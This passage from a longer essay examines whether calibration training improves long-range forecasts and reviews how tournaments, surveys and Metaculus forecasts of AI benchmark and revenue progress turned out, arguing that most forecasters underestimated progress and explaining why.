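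Experts may do better when asked about a technology's characteristics instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then use the record of similar technologies to estimate how fast the technology's cost will fall. When the method's developers checked it against past costs of wind and solar power, its ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs.

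### Three or four rounds in a career

Someone who makes a ten-year forecast and waits for the outcome before trying again will complete three or four rounds in a career, while a weather forecaster completes hundreds in a year.

The long-range forecaster could make 200 forecasts at once. After ten years she would have enough outcomes to measure her calibration, unless many of them depended on the same cause. But she would have only two or three chances to change her method and see whether the change worked. The world may also have changed by then. Some of the forecasts Mullins collected were about the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, which no longer exist.

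How much scarce feedback matters depends on what the forecaster needs to learn. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, nearly all the improvement followed the first round of feedback, so one round might be enough for a simple lesson such as "my ranges are too narrow". Learning to predict which countries will build a nuclear bomb takes much more feedback, because the forecaster has to work out which of many possible causes matter.

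A person who makes forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years can get some feedback by scoring the five-year ones while waiting for the rest. Tetlock and colleagues found that the nuclear experts, who were more accurate at first, also lost accuracy more slowly. This suggests that early accuracy is some guide to later accuracy, but the evidence comes from only one group on one subject.

Even a complete record covers only one of the ways history could have gone. The nuclear experts gave an average probability of 5% to a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007, while non-experts gave 13%. No war happened, so the experts scored better. If one had happened, the experts would have scored worse, with an average score of 0.85 across their 10- and 25-year forecasts, compared with 0.73 for non-experts (higher is worse).

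The absence of nuclear war doesn't settle which group was closer to the real risk. Even with a 5% chance of nuclear war every year, there would have been about a 28% chance of 25 years without one. Tetlock and colleagues suggest giving forecasters practice on simulations, which can be run many times and produce quick answers. The value of this practice would depend on how closely the simulations resemble the world.

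### Whether general overconfidence is enough

Calibration training should arguably help long-range forecasters even without long-range feedback. Nearly everyone is overconfident, and training makes people less confident, sometimes on new subjects too, so long-range forecasters should also benefit from lowering their confidence. This argument works only if they are overconfident in their long-range forecasts.

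Some long-range forecasters seem to have been overconfident. Kahn and Wiener called their 100 innovations very likely, and fewer than half arrived on time. If "very likely" meant anything above 50%, they were overconfident. The experts in the energy study gave ranges that missed too often. In *Expert Political Judgment*, miscalibration was large enough for training to make a real difference, but the scores quoted here are squared, so they don't show whether the experts were overconfident or underconfident.

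The 25-year forecasts are less favourable to the argument. People's average probability was about six points too high on nuclear weapons and three points too low on borders. Most of these probabilities were below 50%, so being less confident that nothing would change would have meant giving higher numbers. On average, that would have improved the forecasts on borders and worsened those on nuclear weapons.

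Suppose a forecaster gives every change a 10% chance, and training leads her to say 20% instead. The table shows how this affects her miscalibration at the actual 25-year base rates.

| Subject | Changes that happened | Miscalibration at 10% | Miscalibration at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 12% | 0.0004 | 0.0064 |
| Borders | 23% | 0.0169 | 0.0009 |

The same habit makes her much better calibrated on one subject and much worse on the other. The real forecasters' errors also varied within a subject. When non-experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, it did so only 55% of the time. The lowest such answer on their scale was 60%, so these forecasts were overconfident, even though their typical low forecast was, if anything, underconfident because it was too high.

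A trainee who tries to be less confident may also move her forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that the cost of batteries will halve within ten years. She is 80% sure that it won't, so a less confident forecast would be closer to 50%, perhaps 30%. But she may think modesty means doubting the bold prediction and say 10%, which makes her more confident. In a field where experts have repeatedly underestimated progress, this mistake would make her forecasts worse.

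None of these studies compared people with and without calibration training. Coefficient Giving may eventually have some evidence, because many of its staff took several hours of training and it planned to keep recording their long-range forecasts. But Muehlhauser admits that many of those forecasts are too vague to score. Staff write them quickly while preparing grants, and it is often impossible or too much work to state precisely what matters most to a grant.

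## How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Most of the forecasts of AI progress that researchers have checked looked ahead three years or less, and many were about benchmarks, for which developers publish their results. The forecasters had very different preparation and included paid forecasters, superforecasters, AI researchers, readers of a newsletter and users of Metaculus.

### Steinhardt's contests, 2021 to 2023

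In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. He recruited 60 to 70 people through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. The table shows how they did in the first year.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
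| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to mislead the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters also gave ranges. On MATH and MMLU, the result fell outside the range they were 90% sure of.

The size of the miss on MATH was partly due to chance. The record was about 7% until Minerva reached 50.3%, and its developers published that score on the day the forecasts came due. If they had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Still, hardly anyone had thought such a jump likely. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and they gave only about a 25% chance that it would be above 50% by then,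 four years after Minerva reached that level.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with other people's. The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning that he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The best MMLU score rose to 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus community forecast from the same day was similar and slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range, even though they had an extra month to decide.

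Steinhardt calls both himself and Metaculus well calibrated, but two results are too few to show that. A forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time would still have both results fall within those ranges about half the time.

Steinhardt also credits calibration practice for part of his performance. His median forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 80.7%, close to the 80% median from a group of AI experts, but he put his 95th percentile at 97.5% and they put theirs at 95%. A year later, the Metaculus community gave a 15% chance to a score above the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance to a score above his. He thinks he set the higher 95th percentile because he had practised calibration more, and adds that most novices underestimate how wide a 95% range needs to be.

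Calibration courses teach people to widen their ranges, so his explanation is plausible. But it concerns only one end of one person's range. The result wasn't yet known, so he checked the range against a later forecast. He was also an AI researcher who had spent a year studying how other people's forecasts of the same benchmark had gone wrong.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The experts in that comparison came from a much larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran it with 169 participants between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were superforecasters who, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, had become known through the Good Judgment Project's tournaments.

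Participants discussed and revised their forecasts in four stages over four months. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about the greatest risks could persuade each other, and whether people who were accurate on short-term questions tended to hold particular views about the long term.

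By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
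| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, 50% is a fairer standard than 100%. The true score will be above a well-calibrated forecaster's middle estimate half the time, so the probability she gives to a score at least as high as the true one will average about 50% over many questions. By that standard, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were much further off.

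The organisers asked in which year AI would win Olympiad gold, so that question could be scored by mid-2025 only because AI had already won. Leaving it out raises the superforecasters' average to about 12% and the experts' to about 30%, so both groups still gave low probabilities to what happened. But the other three results are benchmark scores that rose together because language models improved, which makes them much weaker evidence than three unrelated results.

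Knowledge of recent research seems to have helped the experts. In the first stage, at about the time Minerva reached 50% on MATH, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the score would exceed 55% in 2024. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters hadn't accounted for Minerva and that the experts may simply have heard of it in time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts considerably, but not enough.

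Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst of these groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

The experts' advantage on AI may reflect a general expectation of faster technical progress, which made their forecasts about climate technology worse than those of superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. However, the climate technology experts and the AI experts are different people, so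 they may have had different reasons for their optimism.

Individual forecasters did no better than rules that predict no change or extend the current trend. These rules are hard to beat when many questions concern slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, but the no-change rule would have failed badly on AI benchmarks.

Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between superforecasters and experts. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute found no link between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

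### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The tournament forecasters predicted two or three years ahead at a time when few people used language models. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast one year ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, analysed the answers with the organisers.

The 421 participants were volunteers who had not been selected for accuracy. AI Digest found them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About 73% had some professional or academic experience with AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half thought that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030. A few had strong forecasting credentials, including Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting and came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests and came 14th.

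The table compares the volunteers' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
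| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

The volunteers were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and missed badly only on Cybench, a hacking test on which they underestimated progress. Many had doubted that AI companies would report high scores on hacking tests, because high scores might invite more scrutiny. The volunteers overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, so they didn't underestimate progress everywhere.

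People who answered the survey late had much better information than those who answered early. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. The organisers updated the reference scores several weeks later.

Short timelines don't seem to explain the volunteers' accuracy. Those who expected machines to outperform workers by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A few people predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest that the survey's background notes implied was possible, so they had apparently not thought very carefully about the questions.

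The volunteers did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many volunteers expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold, so their forecasts would have been too low even with the right starting figure.

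But they overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4% in 2024. The actual figure was about 0.6%.

Volunteers in the survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60% for a higher rating in cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

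The published medians show whether the group as a whole expected too much or too little, but not whether individual volunteers were well calibrated. A group's median can be accurate even when nearly all its members are far too confident in their own forecasts.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute is collecting forecasts that could answer that question. In June 2025 it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of 339 experts as well as superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the experts as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential people in policy. The institute chose experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so it selected for knowledge and standing. Most of the superforecasters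 came from the IARPA tournament, and the rest had done very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website.

For most quantities, panellists give a middle estimate, a lower figure that they think the truth has a 25% chance of falling below, and an upper figure that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. A well-calibrated panellist's range should therefore contain the truth half the time. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote down their reasons, so they gave their answers far more thought than the people in Tetlock's nuclear study did.

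Few LEAP questions have reached their deadlines, but AI has already passed or nearly reached several of the forecasts.

| Question | Median forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest software task AI can do with 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
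| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |

The programming forecast proved wrong almost at once. Panellists answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. The median expert hadn't expected that score until the end of 2030. The test was small, however, and the experts' forecast of 14% was only about three problems too low. One reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five, while 14% amounts to about two.

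The forecast about software tasks uses a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert and finds the length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel had expected roughly that much progress over the rest of the year.

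By then, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts on this measure. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 more than experts had. They seem to have learned from their earlier underestimates, although the institute hasn't yet shown whether their new forecasts are better.

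### Todd's comparison and questions that resolve early

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares these results with public statements and Todd's own forecasts as a LEAP panellist. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most over the previous 18 months, and that experts underestimated it less. He thinks leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. In his view, what they said would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months.

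Todd rates *AI 2027*, a detailed story of very fast progress, as one of the most accurate written scenarios. Actual progress had been 70–90% as fast as in the story. Revenue grew faster than in the story, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic growth or employment by now, as large effects haven't appeared.

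Todd's own forecasts illustrate the difference between bias and calibration. In 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 40% a year before that date. His LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was also far too low. His other three forecasts were inside his ranges or on course to be. If he gave the usual LEAP ranges, three out of five is about what a well-calibrated forecaster would get. Both misses were too low, which could be a sign of bias, but five forecasts are too few to tell.

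Any count of forecasts that AI has "already beaten" is biased toward making forecasters look too cautious, because it includes events that happened early but not those that may still miss their deadlines. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 50% chance of happening within ten years, and those probabilities are exactly right. If the risk is constant, about 13 of the events will happen in the first two years, and the other 87 questions will still be open. Someone who checks her record then will see that every resolved question resolved as yes and wrongly conclude that she was far too cautious.

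*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows the effect in more than 435,000 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events had happened before their questions were due to close. Including them still added about 1.5 percentage points to the share of events that happened, enough to make the forecasters look noticeably more cautious than they were.

The effect could be much larger for LEAP, where so few questions have reached their deadlines. Because a record benchmark score can't fall, a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in July but can't prove too high until the year is over. The fairest evidence comes from questions whose fixed deadlines have passed, such as those in the AI Digest survey and the benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament. On those, forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress, but they were sometimes close and occasionally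 too high. Still, the effect can't easily explain early LEAP results in which AI passed a forecast for 2030 in 2026.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers have answered such questions for longer than anyone else. In 2016 Katja Grace asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and 352 replied. She repeated the survey in summer 2022 with about 740 people. In both surveys, respondents needed only to have published research, and the questions covered events from a few years to several decades away.

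In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared both surveys with events up to 2023. The 2016 group's forecasts looked very good. Of the dates he could judge, six were too early and six too late, and the group predicted the exact year AI would write a good high-school history essay. The 2022 group did much worse. All nine milestones that had arrived came earlier than its median estimate.

The 2022 group's middle estimates were all for 2024 or later, so any milestone that AI reached by 2023 had to count as early. But Alexander also reports that eight of the nine milestones reached came before the date by which the researchers thought there was a 10% chance of reaching them. If the group had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever arrive that early, so the group did underestimate how fast AI would progress.

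AI had already reached several of the milestones when the survey went out. A program had beaten leading poker players in 2019, for instance, but the researchers predicted this for 2027. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened. That wouldn't explain their errors on five other milestones, which they expected to take between four and ten years and which ChatGPT reached three months after the survey.

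The forecasters were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. They expected the first milestone to be beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which AI still hadn't done by 2023.

Alexander suspects that many researchers picked a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted dates typically moved three years later, half as far as they would have if researchers had given the same number of years both times. If people say "about six years" for any fairly hard problem, that answer will look accurate in 2016 and wrong in 2022. The good results of 2016 may therefore be due more to luck than to knowledge.

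### Forecasts about mathematics

The largest surprises have come in mathematics. In 2016, researchers expected AI to prove theorems good enough for top journals by 2066. By 2022, they had moved the date to 2037. In another survey, conducted in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054.

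In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. The table lists earlier forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems.

| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | More than 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 |
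| Second half of 2025 | LEAP experts | 60% chance by 2040 that AI solves one or substantially helps |
| From August 2025 | Todd, as a LEAP panellist | 7% chance by December 2027 |
| Summer 2026 | Top human and AI forecasters | 5% chance during 2026 |

Alexander (2026) reports the summer forecast in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* and treats it as one of a series of similar failures. By itself, it is weak evidence of poor calibration, since about one in twenty events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 5% will happen. But these forecasters were looking only a few months ahead and knew the past year's results, and similar forecasters had given the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance.

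The LEAP experts gave the event a 60% chance over 15 years, and it seems to have happened, so their forecast looks much better than the other three. But a longer deadline can make the same view of progress look far more accurate. If the chance is the same every year, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year, close to the 5% that others gave for 2026.

The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. Murphy and colleagues estimate that disagreement between people accounts for about half of the total variation in LEAP forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

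Forecasters got some questions in mathematics right, such as the 2025 FrontierMath score, which the AI Digest volunteers predicted to within a percentage point. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. An accurate forecast of the benchmark could therefore accompany a badly wrong forecast about research.

### The Metaculus record

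Metaculus has the longest continuous record of community forecasts about AI. Its users choose which questions to answer and see their scores as questions resolve. The site calculates both a plain community forecast and a version that gives more weight to people with better track records.

*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a 2021 analysis, found weak and inconclusive signs that the Metaculus community had expected more AI progress than occurred. Most later studies suggested that forecasters had expected too little.

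In 2023 Metaculus analysed its whole record on AI questions. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207 and the weighted version 0.182, both only a little better than the 0.25 you get by always saying 50%. Metaculus argues that the questions were hard and that a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily get such a score. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The result is therefore compatible with perfect calibration and a weak ability to tell which events would happen, but 64 questions are too few to rule out considerable miscalibration.

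The community did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. The score for these works like a Brier score averaged over every possible threshold. The community scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the whole range. A version that gave more weight to people with better records did slightly worse, at 0.103. A Metaculus researcher discussing the results said the community had been overconfident on its worst questions. The weighted version pushes forecasts further towards the extremes, which makes such errors worse.

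Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked for bias in forecasts on a separate set of questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, with prizes for accuracy. The horizons ran from six months to more than six years, and 69 of the 111 questions had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, but the community underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

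A trainer who saw only the overall result would have corrected nothing, while seeing only the benchmark results would have led the trainer to tell people to expect more progress, making their other forecasts worse. Prieto also doubts that all the questions were about AI progress. Some were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others were about the number of papers over six months, which may depend mainly on when conferences take place.

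The community's ranges also left far too little room for disappointing results, the kind of error that calibration courses try to correct. When the true figure fell below the community's median, it was more often below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. A well-calibrated forecaster would have four times as many results between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

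About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread of probability, but their average score was well below the Metaculus average for all questions that ask for a number or a date. Alexander cites a similar comparison for yes-or-no questions, in which the community beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 0.88 points on 56 AI questions and 1.25 points on all 1,373. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

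Longer horizons made no clear difference in Prieto's data, though he could compare only questions that resolved in under a year with those that resolved in about two. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about forecasting since then.

### No randomised test on AI questions

None of these studies randomly assigned people to calibration training and then scored their forecasts about AI, so the evidence on whether the training carries over to AI is all indirect. Steinhardt's remark about his own practice is the closest to direct evidence. Comparing superforecasters with experts can't show whether the training carries over, because the two groups differ in knowledge, experience and expectations about technology as well as in calibration.

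*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of resolved forecasts for measuring calibration among the field's main weaknesses. Language models largely drafted this RAND review, and researchers checked it. LEAP could help with both problems. Its panellists already state ranges every month, so the institute could offer a calibration course to a randomly chosen half of them and compare the two halves' forecasts. It would need questions about many different aspects of AI, not just benchmarks that all rise with the same new model. It would also have to wait until every deadline had passed before scoring anyone, because earlier scores would favour the people who predicted the fastest progress.

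## Why skilled forecasters underestimated AI progress

### Width and centre

A forecaster's range can miss the true value because it is too narrow, which is the error calibration courses mainly address, or because it is centred too high or too low, as in the experts' forecasts of energy costs.

Suppose a forecaster predicts an AI system's benchmark score with a bell curve centered on 40% and a spread (standard deviation) of 10 points. She is then about two-thirds sure that the score will fall between 30% and 50%. The system scores 70%. The table compares her forecast with three others she could have made.

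| Centre | Spread | Distance to the result | 90% range | Chance given to 70% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 points | 3 spreads | 24–56% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 15 points | 2 spreads | 15–65% | 2.3% |
| 40% | 30 points | 1 spread | 0–89% | 16% |
| 60% | 10 points | 1 spread | 44–76% | 16% |

Widening the spread to 15 points makes such a high score about 17 times as likely under her forecast, but the result still falls outside her 90% range. She would have to triple the spread to gain as much from widening alone as from moving the centre to 60%. Her range would then cover nearly the whole scale and be useless for planning.

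The same arithmetic applies to the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave chances of 9%, 7% and 20% to the scores that AI reached on three benchmarks. If their forecasts were roughly bell-shaped, widening them by half would have raised those chances to about 19%, 17% and 29%. The domain experts gave 21%, 25% and 44% in their original forecasts.

When ranges are centred correctly but too narrow, results fall above them about as often as below. Forecasts of AI benchmarks have missed mostly on the low side, which suggests that low best guesses were a larger problem than narrow ranges. The two errors overlap, because a forecaster who suspects that her best guess could be 30 points off should give a wider range.

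### Habits that pay in politics

One proposed cause is that good forecasters developed their skills on questions where little changes. Sempere suggests in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for short-term questions but may be a bad one for longer-term ones. He adds that forecasters may not know where such intuitions came from, which would make them hard to set aside.

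His example is a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year. A forecaster who says 2% every year is exactly right, but her Brier score is 0.0004 in each year without a pandemic, while a colleague who always says 0% gets a perfect 0. The colleague stays ahead until a pandemic occurs, and the chance of 30 years without one is about 55%. Selecting forecasters on a few years of tournament scores would tend to favor the colleague.

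The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a rule that predicts no change. This offers some support for the idea that expecting little change helps on most questions, and forecasters could easily keep that habit despite a few bad results on AI.

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) describes people who forecast AI capabilities well but politics less well. They did well on AI by taking steady exponential trends seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Most of its technical forecasts held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then develop into agents, but most of its political and cultural forecasts did not. Both these people and the skilled forecasters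 who underestimated AI progress seem to have taken habits that suited one subject and applied them to another.

But a general habit of expecting little change can't be the whole explanation. The same tournament's superforecasters expected too much of climate technology, when that habit should have led them to expect too little. Not all skilled generalists doubt AI, either. Sempere describes his own forecasting group, Samotsvety, as relatively bullish about AI transforming the world, though its forecast for competition mathematics was also far too low.

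Base rates may have misled forecasters because AI developers keep changing their training methods and the amount of computing power they use. A base rate is a good guide when whatever produces the events stays much the same, as it roughly does for elections or coups. In AI, the average yearly gain over the past five years may reflect a process that developers no longer use.

### Reading a curve as a line

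Benchmark scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so over time they tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Log-odds are a convenient way to describe such a curve. They are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the score, so a score of 50% has log-odds of zero and a score of 5% has log-odds of −2.94. If log-odds rise by the same amount each year, the score follows an S-shaped curve.

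Suppose AI scores 5% on a benchmark and gains 1.5 in log-odds a year. A forecaster who has seen only the first two scores draws a straight line through them.

| Year | Log-odds | Score | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.94 | 5% | (known) |
| 1 | −1.44 | 19% | (known) |
| 2 | 0.06 | 51% | 33% |
| 3 | 1.56 | 83% | 47% |

By year 3 her forecast is 36 points too low, although progress hasn't sped up on the log-odds scale. The error reverses near the top of the scale, where a straight line through the scores for years 2 and 3 would put year 4 at 114%, while the curve gives about 96%.

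Todd says he made much the same mistake. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, and he had treated it as more like a rise from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, the rise from 2% to 4% is 0.71, compared with 0.81 for 10% to 20% and 0.20 for 10% to 12%.

Progress is especially hard to extrapolate from scores near the bottom of the curve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, mentions a benchmark on which GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, leading many people to expect that real progress would take years. A straight line through those scores reaches only 10% in 2028. Using log-odds would have helped little, because 0% has no finite log-odds and a forecaster therefore couldn't calculate a rate from the two scores.

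Even with a good record, she would need to guess next year's rate. The AI Digest survey shows how much that rate can vary. The table converts the volunteers' median forecasts and the results for 2025 into gains in log-odds. For the first two benchmarks, it measures gains from the score of OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced soon after the survey opened.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Gain forecast | Actual gain |
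|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 1.1 | 2.1 |

AI models' scores rose about four times as much on Cybench as on SWE-bench Verified in the same year. Flawed or unusually hard problems may have held the SWE-bench score down. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run on the test had together solved only 87% of the problems.

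A few dozen volunteers explained their forecasts, and their reasons only partly fit the idea that people treat curved trends as straight lines. Some of those whose Cybench forecasts were too low hadn't extended any trend and said only that the tasks looked hard. On SWE-bench Verified, some volunteers argued that scores rise fast on the steep part of an S-curve, and the median forecast was too high.

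The largest early miss was also too big for this explanation to account for. The highest score on the MATH benchmark rose from about 7% to 50% in the year to June 2022, a gain of 2.6 in log-odds. Someone who had expected a gain of 1.5 would have predicted 25%, which is half the actual score, though twice what the paid forecasters predicted. The gain in the following year was 0.8.

### Fast trends and old figures

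Todd also says that early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last or slow to its earlier rate. He often forecast a figure halfway between the two trends, which was too low because the faster one continued.

Choosing a midpoint between the old trend and the new one was a reasonable way to hedge. Suppose the old trend points to a score of 30% and the new one to 60%, and both seem equally likely to continue. A best guess of 45% will probably be off by about 15 points either way. A range from 25% to 65% would cover both possibilities, so the wide ranges that calibration courses teach would have helped. But if the faster trend continues year after year, a forecaster who keeps choosing the midpoint will be too low each time.

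Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament seem to have expected growth in AI training spending to slow much more sharply than Epoch AI assumed in a model of AI progress. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the two sets of figures. The superforecasters put spending on the largest training run at $35 million, while Epoch AI put it at $60 million. The superforecasters expected this spending to grow by 6–11% a year, and Epoch AI assumed 34–91%.

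If Epoch AI was right, the low starting figure alone makes every later estimate too low by a factor of 1.7. The low growth rate matters less at first but much more later. Even between the closest ends of the two ranges, 11% and 34%, the gap is a factor of about 1.5 after two years and 6.6 after ten. Epoch AI's figures were also assumptions, so the comparison shows how far the superforecasters differed from specialists, but not how accurate they were. The tournament closed to new forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

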